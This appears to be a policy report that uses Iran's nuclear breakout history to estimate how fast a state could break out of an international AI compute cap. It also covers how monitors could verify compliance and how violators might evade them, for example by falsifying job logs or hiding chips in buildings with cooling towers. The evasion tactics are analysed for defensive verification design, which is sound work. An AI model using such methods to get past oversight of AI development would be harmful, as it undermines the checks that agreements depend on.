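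These projections assume that the new centrifuges would perform as Iranian officials advertised and that Iran would install them all promptly. *One Year to Implementation of the JCPOA*, an Israeli assessment by Landau, Asculai and Stein from the end of 2016, reported a longer estimate, in which the breakout time from year 13 would be four months. The Institute for Science and International Security made that estimate using details, obtained by the Associated Press, of Iran's confidential plan to install several thousand newer centrifuges from year 11.

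Supporters of the deal replied that inspections would continue after the limits ended, some of them permanently. The Bipartisan Policy Center thought inspections would not help once Iran could make enough material for a bomb before anyone could respond. It put that threshold at about four weeks, based on a 30-day dispute procedure. The full snapback procedure takes 65 days, so by the center's reasoning the threshold should be nearer nine weeks. The time Iran was estimated to need in year 13 is barely longer than that, and governments would no longer have snapback by then.

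A better reply is that 10 weeks was roughly the breakout time before the deal. In the worst case, Iran would in 2028 be back where it started, after twelve years in which governments could have negotiated an extension or Iran might have changed. Landau and her co-authors found this too hopeful. They feared that Iran would wait for the limits to end and then expand its programme with everyone's approval, however it behaved towards its neighbours. In JINSA's *Leaving the JCPOA Behind* (2020), a group of American critics that included Takeyh argued that any expiry should depend on the IAEA concluding that Iran's programme was peaceful, instead of on a date.

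The critics' strongest argument was that the limits would expire, because this was a problem even if Iran complied and other states acted promptly. It was a good reason to negotiate a longer deal before the late 2020s, but a weak reason to leave the deal in 2018, when the limits still had years to run.

### The American withdrawal and Iran's open breaches

Iran mostly complied at first. Even Landau and colleagues accepted that it had "in the main" kept to the terms in the first year. They reported that it twice exceeded the 130-tonne limit on heavy water, which certain reactors use, and that on one of those occasions it kept producing for two weeks after the IAEA warned it. Critics had predicted this kind of minor cheating, but heavy water had no bearing on how fast Iran could enrich uranium. The Arms Control Association reports that in January 2019 the director of national intelligence,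 Dan Coats, still put the breakout time at about a year.

By then the United States had already left. President Trump announced the withdrawal in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. He objected that the deal would expire and did not cover Iran's missiles or its allied militias, and he was not responding to a breakout. The one-year standard guarded against Iran abandoning the limits, but not against the other side leaving the deal first.

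Iran waited a year while the remaining parties failed to make up for the American sanctions, then began to exceed the limits in May 2019. It told the IAEA about each step in advance, and inspectors measured the results. By June 2020, it was running more than 6,100 IR-1s and several hundred advanced centrifuges, enriching to 4.5 percent instead of 3.67, and holding 1,088 kg of low-enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association reported breakout estimates of three to six months at that point, and JINSA estimated roughly four months in September.

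Iranian officials said they would reverse these steps if they got the promised relief from sanctions. The Arms Control Association found this credible because the steps were public, limited and easy to undo. *Timing bombs and the temporal dynamics of Iranian nuclear security* (Beasley and Mehvar, 2024) similarly concluded that the sanctions pushed Iran to "accelerate, but not dash". The American pressure therefore shortened Iran's breakout time, although it was meant to lengthen it.

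Other governments did little to stop the decline. Britain, France and Germany opened the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 but did not take the matter to the Security Council. That August, the United States claimed that it could still trigger snapback, and 13 of the Council's other 14 members objected, mainly because the United States had left the deal. The negotiators had designed snapback so that Russia or China could not veto it, but they had not foreseen an argument about who was entitled to use it. An explosion at the Natanz centrifuge assembly plant in July 2020 had more effect than these governments did. JINSA thought it delayed a large expansion of enrichment by at least a year, though it left the existing breakout time unchanged.

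Attempts to revive the deal failed after Joe Biden became president. Iran's parliament had passed a law requiring faster enrichment, and Ebrahim Raisi, Iran's president from 2021, slowed the return to talks, according to Beasley and Mehvar. Iran began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and to 60 percent that April. In February 2023, Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy, told Congress that Iran could make enough material for one bomb in about 12 days. In May 2025, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that this would probably take less than a week.

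These official estimates are plausible because Iran had already done nearly all of the enrichment work. By June 2025, it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's measure if enriched further. Bringing a tenth of that stock to weapons grade would take only about 80 SWU. The 5,060 IR-1s that the deal had permitted could do this in about a week, not counting the time needed to rearrange them.

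| Date | State of the deal | Estimated breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2013 | no agreement in force | 2–3 months |
| January 2019 | United States out, Iran complying | about 12 months |
| June 2020 | Iran exceeding limits in stages | 3–6 months |
| February 2023 | Iran enriching to 60 percent | about 12 days |
| May 2025 | larger stock of 60 percent uranium | probably less than a week |

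The breakout time that the Bipartisan Policy Center had expected in year 16 arrived in year 8.

Governments had enough warning in these years, but they could not agree on a response. Six years passed between Iran's first announced breach and the first attack on its enrichment plants by another country's air force. Iran announced the breaches itself, so governments did not have to prove them. But the Europeans blamed the United States for starting the crisis, Russia and China opposed new pressure, and no single increase in enrichment seemed to justify a war. The critics had been right about small steps, although they had expected Iran to hide or dispute them.

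The defenders were also right that a short breakout time did not amount to a decision to build a weapon. For more than two years Iran could have produced the material for a bomb within a fortnight, but it did not do so. American intelligence agencies still believed that it had halted its warhead work in 2003. Iran may not have wanted a bomb, or it may have feared what would happen if it tried to build one. But with so short a breakout time, no sanctions procedure would have been fast enough to matter if Iran had decided to build one.

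### The strikes of June 2025 and the return of UN sanctions

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its inspection obligations for failing to explain old uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day, after a 60-day American deadline for a new nuclear deal had passed. On June 22, American forces bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan in about 25 minutes. Ten years earlier, Hayden and his co-authors had doubted that the United States would use force. It did so after abandoning the original deal and failing to negotiate a new one, although no government had shown that Iran was rushing to build a bomb.

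The strikes badly damaged or destroyed the three enrichment plants known to be working. Early assessments of the resulting delay ranged from a few months, in a leaked American intelligence report, to about two years, according to US officials. Before the strikes, American agencies thought that Iran would need three to six months to produce the uranium and build a bomb. A Reuters report in the Miami Herald in May 2026, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, put their estimate after the strikes at nine months to a year.

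These figures estimate the time Iran would need to finish a weapon, counted from a decision to build one, not from the date of the strikes. They can't be compared with the breakout times in the table, which cover only the time needed to produce the uranium. Based on the midpoint of each range, the bombing added about six months.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026, partly to prevent it from getting a bomb. Two months later, the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build one was still nine months to a year. Most American attacks had targeted conventional forces, and Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, told Reuters that the uranium was probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach. Iran might need longer than estimated, because Israel had killed leading nuclear scientists. David Albright, the former inspector,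 argued that their deaths made it more doubtful that an Iranian bomb would work. The two sides signed a memorandum to end the war in June, but the ceasefire collapsed in July.

Britain, France and Germany finally triggered snapback between the two wars, on August 28, 2025, by notifying the Security Council that Iran was in significant breach. They relied on the dispute procedure they had opened in 2020, so they went directly to the 30-day stage. On September 19, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four of the nine votes it needed. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got only four, and the sanctions returned on the night of September 27, three weeks before the right to restore them would have lapsed. As the negotiators had intended, Russia and China could not block the sanctions, though they refused to recognise them as valid.

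Snapback did less well at changing Iran's conduct. The currency weakened and food prices rose, but Iran did not readmit inspectors to the bombed sites. Its parliament had already passed a law on June 25 suspending cooperation with the IAEA, as UN News (2025) reported. On September 9, Iran and the agency had agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iran took no steps to carry out the Cairo agreement, declared it void, and formally ended it in November after a further resolution by the IAEA's board. The sanctions gave Iran a reason to abandon the agreement, though it might never have honoured it anyway.

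More than fourteen months later, the sanctions have not restored the inspections, let alone the limits. Goldston's doubts seem justified, although a second war means this isn't a fair test of sanctions alone.

The ordinary route through the IAEA was as slow as the critics had feared. Some of the evidence about undeclared sites came from an archive that Israel seized in 2018, and JINSA complained in 2020 that Iran was obstructing access to those sites. The board made its finding in 2025 but did not report Iran to the Security Council until September 9, 2026. That was the first such report in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), and it passed by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions.

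Accounts differ on the grounds for the report. ABC News ties it to the old uranium traces and the June 2025 finding, whereas the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) emphasises Iran's refusal to open the bombed sites and dates a non-compliance finding to June 2026. Counting from the June 2025 finding, the board took 15 months to report Iran. Russia and China can veto any new sanctions, and nobody can use snapback again.

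### What inspectors no longer know

Before June 2025, the IAEA could state Iran's stock of 60 percent uranium to a tenth of a kilogram. A year later, it told governments it could give no information about the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month, so the 440.9 kg still quoted in late 2026 is an old measurement.

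The agency believes that about half of this uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that the IAEA and Western governments think most of the stock survived, though they cannot confirm it. Stephen's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* reported in November 2026 that the IAEA did not know exactly where a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan was, or whether it contained any nuclear material. The United States has offered up to $20 million for information about the programme.

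Iran's foreign ministry spokesman rejected the charge of non-compliance, saying that Iran had denied access because the United States and Israel had bombed the sites, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Its ambassador to the agency said that safe access was physically impossible. In November, Iran told the agency that talks about monitoring could not go ahead while the American president was threatening further strikes, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). A deputy foreign minister added that the damaged sites would stay closed until the war ended for good, and suggested that inspections might help the Americans judge how well their weapons had worked. Iran would also gain from keeping the sites closed if it wanted to hide the uranium, so we can't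 tell from its explanation what it is doing there. Stephen found no verified evidence that Iran has moved closer to a bomb.

The strikes may have reduced the warning governments would get of an Iranian bomb. Before the strikes, if monthly checks would have revealed the removal of uranium from a declared store within a month, and a finished bomb took three to six months, governments would have had two to five months of warning. They now expect Iran to need nine to twelve months, but by November 2026 the IAEA's inspectors had not seen the material for 17 months, so governments might notice its removal much later. If the detection delay has grown to seven months, the warning time is again two to five months, and any longer delay gives them less warning than they had before the strikes. The delay may be far shorter than seven months, because foreign intelligence services also watch the tunnels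 and Israel has shown that it can penetrate Iran's programme.

President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Inspectors would then have to trace uranium that may have been buried, moved or partly used, and account for centrifuges made while they were away, before anyone could calculate a new breakout time with confidence. In *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*, Furlong reports that former officials who had worked on the earlier talks expected verification to be a "heavy slog".

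## Estimating breakout time under a compute cap

Breakout time for AI, like breakout time for uranium, is the work still to be done divided by the speed of the machines available to do it. Analysts of Iran's program argued mostly about the machines, but the amount of work is the bigger unknown for AI. Sales records show roughly how many chips exist and who owns most of them, while better methods keep reducing the computation that a dangerous model needs.

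### The calculation step by step

An estimate takes five steps.

1. Choose the breakout endpoint, such as a model that matches a particular existing one, and estimate the FLOP needed to train it with the methods the violator knows.
2. Count the chips the violator can use, in H100-equivalents.
3. Subtract the work the violator can skip because it already has a model to build on. The remainder is the compute still needed.
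4. Divide this by the number of chips, times the speed of each chip, times the utilisation. Utilisation is the share of its rated speed that a chip achieves in a real run, where it spends much of its time waiting for data.
5. Add the time needed to prepare the site, run experiments and test the result.

breakout time = preparation + experiments + compute still needed ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation) + testing

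A run of 10^27 FLOP that starts from nothing would take about 290 days on 100,000 chips, if each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and runs at 40 percent utilisation (10^27 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds). A million chips would finish it in 29 days, and 10,000 chips would need about 8 years.

The largest training run with a public estimate is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. Developers publish few such figures, so larger runs have probably taken place. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts the biggest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5, at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and projects 2 × 10^28 by 2028.

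| H100-equivalents | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 10^27 FLOP (near the 2026 frontier) | 2 × 10^28 FLOP (projected for 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 years | 8 years | 159 years |
| 100,000 | 145 days | 290 days | 16 years |
| 1,000,000 | 14 days | 29 days | 19 months |

An endpoint of 10^27 FLOP therefore corresponds to matching the best models of 2026. If the danger comes from more capable models, a violator needs more compute than that, or better methods.

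The table covers only the run. Preparation takes longest when the violator has to build a data centre. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives about 4 months for the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and 12 months for the fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt data centre. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* uses satellite images to track a site in Memphis, where builders began clearing land in February 2025. The site had 278,000 H100-equivalents running within eight months and 1.11 million within sixteen.

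Experiments can use more compute than the final run. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A violator that has to develop its own methods should therefore expect to need at least twice the computing time of the final run alone. One that copies a known recipe can skip most of the experiments, but this carries some risk. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, called such experiments essential before a developer commits to a long and expensive run. Testing might add another month, though a violator in a hurry could skip the safety tests.

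### Open and covert breakout

In open breakout, a state takes over its own declared data centres and starts training. The chips are already installed, powered and connected, so preparation might take only weeks. Colossus 2 alone could complete the 10^27 run in 26 days. If it reaches the 1.82 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI projects for early 2027, it could finish in 16 days.

A government could use more than one site. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the five leading American developers used a total of about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* calculates that this was probably less than half of the world total. If the government could link all 6.1 million perfectly, it would finish the run in five days. In practice, they are spread over many sites, which would slow the run, but at this scale preparation and testing take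 longer than the training.

A cap on training runs does not lengthen these times if the large data centres remain, because chips that serve customers can switch to training. This is true whether the cap is 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP. The calculation can also start from a desired breakout time and find how many chips a state could hold, which is how negotiators chose the number of Iranian centrifuges. For the 10^27 run to take a full year, a state could hold no more than about 80,000 H100-equivalents in total, one-fourteenth of what Colossus 2 has.

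China's largest sites are smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish the run in just under a year. But Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that China as a whole has 1.12 million chips. Even if each were only half as fast as an H100, together they could do the work in about 52 days, provided China could link them. An open Chinese breakout would be slower than an American one, but other states would still have only a few months.

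An agreement might require notice of withdrawal, which would delay an honest state. Finke recommends four months, based on how quickly a newcomer could build a data centre. A state that already has the data centres could finish the 10^27 run well within that period if it started on the day it gave notice.

Covert breakout uses only hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The run would take 8 years at the smallest of these sites and 290 days at the largest. Suppose a state hides 100,000 H100-equivalents, takes 4 to 12 months to build the site, uses as much compute on experiments as on the run, and tests for a month. It would need 24 to 32 months in total. If it copied a known recipe and skipped the experiments, it would need 15 to 23 months.

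Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect a violator to spread a forbidden run over many small sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips. Estimates of how many chips a state could hide vary widely. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where the deal begins in 2029. That many chips would finish the run in 19 days.

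Open breakout is much faster than a secret project on current numbers, though most discussion of cheating is about secret projects. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* also judges the breakdown of a deal to be a bigger and more underrated risk than a secret project.

### Why the endpoint is harder to fix than a quantity of uranium

The same number of FLOP can produce very different models, whereas 25 kg of uranium-235 is enough for a bomb no matter who enriches it or how. The small model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, also from OpenAI, but does far better on a standard test of general knowledge, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Using more compute doesn't guarantee a better model. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals,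 as Transformer reported.

Much of the recent improvement has come from post-training, which is further training after the main run, for example on problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won’t)* attributes the drop in training compute to OpenAI's growing reliance on post-training. But developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence that progress sped up on three of four measures, and traces this to reasoning models, which developers create through post-training. A breakout endpoint that counts only the main run would miss the gains from post-training.

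The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues therefore has a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on post-training. This ceiling is hard to enforce because sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep outside monitored sites, would reach it in about six months at 40 percent utilisation.

A finished model can also do more if its owner runs it with more compute, by letting it reason for longer or running many copies at once. The world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A violator could reach a dangerous level of activity with a model that looked harmless when a tester ran one copy for a few minutes.

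Researchers also disagree about which capability marks the danger. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause, uses two earlier milestones from the AI Futures Project: an AI that automates the engineering of AI systems, and an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that a leading developer working at full speed takes 18 months to get from the first to the second. Choosing between them would therefore change the breakout time by more than a year, even if everyone agreed on the number of chips.

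An estimate can still be useful if it names a capability and gives the FLOP needed for it as a range. Scher and Thiergart call the size of the main training run only "sometimes a proxy" for risk, and expect that agreements may later have to cover post-training and the use of models. By contrast, Iran's improvements to its centrifuges never required uranium inspectors to revise the significant quantity.

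### How algorithmic progress shortens the time

Algorithmic progress, which usually includes better training data as well as better algorithms, lowers the compute needed to reach a given capability. Finke points out that a cap on training compute does not stop this progress. Estimates of its speed differ enormously.

Gundlach gives the lowest estimate in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finding that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 1.6 a year if the amount of data and the size of the model stay fixed. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for the main run halved about every 8 months (95 percent interval: 5 to 14 months), or a factor of 2.8 a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a factor of 3 from the falling price of using models, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. Amodei guessed a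 factor of 4 in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

More recent estimates are higher. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives a best guess of 10× per year, including post-training, with an 80 percent range from 2× to 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reaches each level of capability with the least compute, so it measures how fast latecomers can catch up. It estimates 60× per year, which means the compute needed halves every two months.

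The next table repeats the example with the 10^27 run replaced by whatever would produce an equally capable model one or two years later.

| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | 10,000 chips, after 1 year | 10,000 chips, after 2 years | 100,000 chips, after 1 year | 100,000 chips, after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 5 years | 3.1 years | 181 days | 113 days |
| 3 | 2.6 years | 11 months | 96 days | 32 days |
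| 10 | 290 days | 29 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 60 | 48 days | under a day | 5 days | 2 hours |

The figures in the last row are not forecasts, since a rate measured over a few years may not last and nobody should expect a developer to train a frontier model in two hours. But even at a factor of 3 per year, near the middle of the older estimates, two years of progress would cut a 290-day run to about a month. By then, 10,000 hidden chips could do as much as 90,000 can today.

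The evidence suggests that a violator would gain less than the highest rates imply. Ho thinks most of the improvement may come from better data, including data that stronger models produce. Distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, also relies on a stronger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with about 3 percent of the compute. A violator could use distillation to catch up with an existing model using little compute, but under a cap there would be no model beyond the frontier to imitate. The rates of 10 or 60 are therefore more plausible for a violator that wants to match the best models of 2026 than for one that wants to surpass them.

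Some improvements also matter more in large runs. In experiments Ho describes, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If that pattern holds for newer methods, a small covert project would get less out of them than a large open one. But the experiments were tiny by today's standards, and Ho calls the extrapolation to frontier scale "heroic", or close to it.

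Progress also changes a violator's best strategy. A state with 10,000 chips would do better to wait than to begin an eight-year run, because a later run using better methods would finish first. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 a year, the state's fastest option would be to wait two years and then train for 11 months, just under three years in total. At a factor of 10, it would wait 15 months and train for 5, about 20 months in total. Epoch AI uses a similar argument to estimate how long training runs can usefully last. The eight-year figure assumes that methods don't improve, so it would badly overstate the breakout time unless the agreement also stopped better methods from reaching the violator.

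### What the violator starts with

The example assumes that the violator starts from nothing, which is unlikely. Anyone can download a finished open-weight model. In October 2026 the best of these, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed at cyber tasks about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI. A spy who stole a closed model would avoid even that delay. If the endpoint is a model that already exists, the violator might need no further compute, and breakout would take only the time needed to copy the model.

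A breakout time calculated from FLOP is informative only if the endpoint is beyond the models a violator can obtain. Suppose a violator steals a model and still has to do a tenth of the 10^27 FLOP. The run would then take 290 days on 10,000 chips or 29 days on 100,000. The right fraction is unknown and will depend on how far the endpoint is beyond the stolen model.

A violator could also start with methods that have already been developed but not used. Under Plan A, companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and an international body then decides which are too dangerous to use. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that a defector could apply all the banned methods almost at once. If progress would otherwise have cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 a year, two years of unused methods would let the violator train with a ninth of the compute from the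 first day. Scher and colleagues avoid this by banning the research itself, but enforcing that ban means detecting research that needs far less equipment than a large training run.

The most uncertain starting advantage is AI that does AI research. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, collected the public evidence in July. In Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model, the self-reported productivity gain was around fourfold, and in a METR study it was about twofold. Both organizations advised great caution. Anthropic also reported an eightfold increase in the lines of code its staff added, but more code doesn't necessarily mean faster research. In a survey of 18 people, 4 thought that Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the tools around it.

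Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling about every month. That figure doesn't measure what the researchers discover. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees (summarised in *Our latest work*). AI is speeding up parts of AI research, but the evidence doesn't yet show that it can do all of it.

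Even a modest speed-up would matter. If researchers worked twice as fast and nothing else held them back, they would make two years of progress in one, and a yearly factor of 3 would become 9. A fourfold speed-up would raise it to 81. Experiments need chips as well as ideas, so the real effect would be smaller, especially for a covert project with few chips.

AI improvement would accelerate if each gain in AI's ability produced more than enough research to achieve the next, and it would taper off otherwise. Ho finds that published estimates fall on both sides of this threshold, so it is unsettled which would happen. If improvement did accelerate, dividing the required FLOP by the violator's computing capacity would greatly overstate the time the violator needed.

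Having fewer chips also slows research less than it slows a training run, which takes ten times as long on a tenth of the hardware. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, so a project with a tenth of the chips works about a third as fast. Forethought reports an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times the compute speeds up AI-driven progress about fivefold. On these assumptions, a covert project with a tenth of a leading developer's chips would take between three and five years to do research that took the developer one year.

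Gan's model combines these influences and so offers a check on the simple method. It has a leader that has stopped and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by absorbing what the leader already knows:

follower's progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Gan sets δ so that the follower absorbs about 11 percent of the remaining gap each month. Absorption supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at first, but contributes less as the gap closes. The follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. If it has as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months. These figures depend on judgments from the AI Futures Project's scenario, so they illustrate how the influences interact and don't predict what any country would do. They also measure only the time to catch up with the leader.

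### The inputs that matter most

In the cases that can be calculated, the number of chips affects breakout time most. Going from 10,000 hidden chips to Colossus 2 shortens the run by a factor of about 110. Moving the endpoint from 10^27 FLOP to the 2 × 10^28 projected for 2028 lengthens it by a factor of 20. Published rates of algorithmic progress imply gains that differ by a factor of nearly 40 after one year and 1,400 after two, so an old estimate is of little use. Starting from a stolen model can remove most of the work. Raising utilisation from 30 to 50 percent shortens the run by only two-fifths.

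In an open breakout in late 2026, a government that can use the 6.1 million H100-equivalents of the five American developers would probably need about two months for a training run of 10^27 FLOP and about eight months for one of 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Both estimates include two months for preparation and testing, and assume that experiments use as much compute as the training run. Efficiency losses from linking many sites would lengthen both estimates, while copying known methods would shorten them.

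For covert breakout with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, the estimate should range from about six months to three years or more. A state could break out in six months if it had 100,000 chips, built the site in four months and started from a stolen model with a tenth of its 10^27 FLOP of training left to do. A state with 10,000 chips would need roughly three years if it started from nothing and waited for better methods. These estimates are for models near today's frontier or a few years beyond it. For superintelligence, the estimate has no upper limit because nobody knows how much compute is needed, and the lower limit depends on how much of the research AI can do itself.

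## Detecting and confirming a violation

How long a violation goes unnoticed depends mostly on where the chips are. Inspectors would already be watching a declared data centre, so they might spot a forbidden training run there within days or weeks. They would have to find a hidden site first, which could take longer than the run. Nobody has tried these methods under a real agreement, and proposals cover what monitors could detect in much more detail than how quickly they would detect it. Any figure for the delay is therefore an estimate or an assumption.

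### Forbidden runs at declared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that monitors could prevent cheating at declared sites if every AI chip were kept at one. Inspectors would have physical access to the chips, and tamper-proof cameras would record anyone who moved or rewired them. But cameras can't show what a chip is computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to check this: security features built into the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors such as power meters.

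Network taps help because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results continually. Serving customers takes much smaller groups of chips, with little traffic between the groups. If chips that were officially serving customers began exchanging data as one large group, a tap could in principle show it within hours.

A careful violator would disguise the run as permitted work, so monitors would also have to check the operator's records. The proposed methods combine into roughly this procedure:

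1. The operator logs every job, including the model, data and code, the chips it used and how long it took.
2. Monitors pick some jobs at random and rerun parts of them on a small cluster that both sides trust. The results should match the log, apart from small rounding differences.
3. Monitors add up how much computing the logged jobs should have taken.
4. Power meters and other sensors give a separate estimate of how much computing the site did.
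5. If the site did more than the log explains, somebody was using it for undeclared work.

Rerunning randomly chosen jobs quickly exposes a log with many false entries. If a share f of the logged jobs is false, the chance that n reruns include at least one false job is 1 − (1 − f)^n. Monitors have a 96 percent chance after 11 reruns if a quarter of the jobs are false, but need 49 reruns for a 95 percent chance if 6 percent are false.

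Rerunning logged jobs won't expose an operator who logs real jobs but exaggerates how much computing they used. The operator could blame inefficient software and use the spare capacity for a secret run. Baker and colleagues therefore want a reliable way to estimate how efficiently a job should run, along with tests for code and data designed to defeat the reruns. Researchers have not solved either problem.

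In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose auditing how AI companies divide their compute. They argue that a basic audit would not withstand determined cheating, but think further measures could reduce the error to about 6 percent. At a large site, that is still a lot of compute. Six percent of Colossus 2 is about 67,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 14 months at 40 percent utilisation. Six percent of the chips used by the five leading American developers is 366,000, which could finish the same run in 79 days if someone managed to link them. A forbidden project inside monitored data centres could therefore have more compute than most secret sites.

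These tools are also not ready. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but expect that violators could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research has advanced a good deal. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the plan's monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, says a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. A shutdown would be far more expensive, but cheating would be easy to see because no chip should be drawing power.

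An open takeover would be obvious at once, and with working tools, monitors should notice a disguised run on a large share of a site within a few weeks. Inspectors might have needed two weeks at Iran's declared plants, a small part of a one-year breakout. The same delay would take up more than half of the 26 days that Colossus 2 needs for the 10^27 run.

### How small a hidden site can be

Satellite images reveal data centres mainly through their cooling equipment. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but removing its 10 megawatts of heat usually takes cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only 3 percent of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A row of towers beside a small building therefore stands out.

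| H100-equivalents at one site | Power | Typical cooling | If nobody hides the site | If a state hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | detectable | difficult to hide, but cannot be ruled out |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | mostly detectable | cannot be ruled out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | much harder to detect | harder still |
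| 100 | 0.1 MW | ordinary air conditioning | no distinctive outward sign | no distinctive outward sign |

The 10-megawatt limit comes from a test of one program, written by Joshua Clymer, that classifies satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be as low as about 3.2 megawatts, or roughly 3,000 H100-equivalents. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect even smaller sites. But the test provides little evidence about sites that somebody is trying to hide. A government could, for example, put the chips in a factory that already has cooling towers.

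Electricity records are of limited use because cryptocurrency mines and some factories, like data centres, draw nearly the same power day and night. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Investigators would also need the local power company's help, and a cheating government could refuse it or falsify the records. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites but need permission to fly over the country.

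How easily a secret site can be detected also depends on its chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images and public documents that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 megawatts of capacity for AI. The campus has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, so if it uses its full capacity, each one takes about 3.5 kilowatts, compared with 1 kilowatt for Nvidia's H100. At that rate, a secret site with similar Chinese chips would reach 10 megawatts with fewer than 3,000 H100-equivalents. Smuggled Nvidia chips would be much easier to hide because they use less power for the same amount of compute.

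### How many chips could go missing

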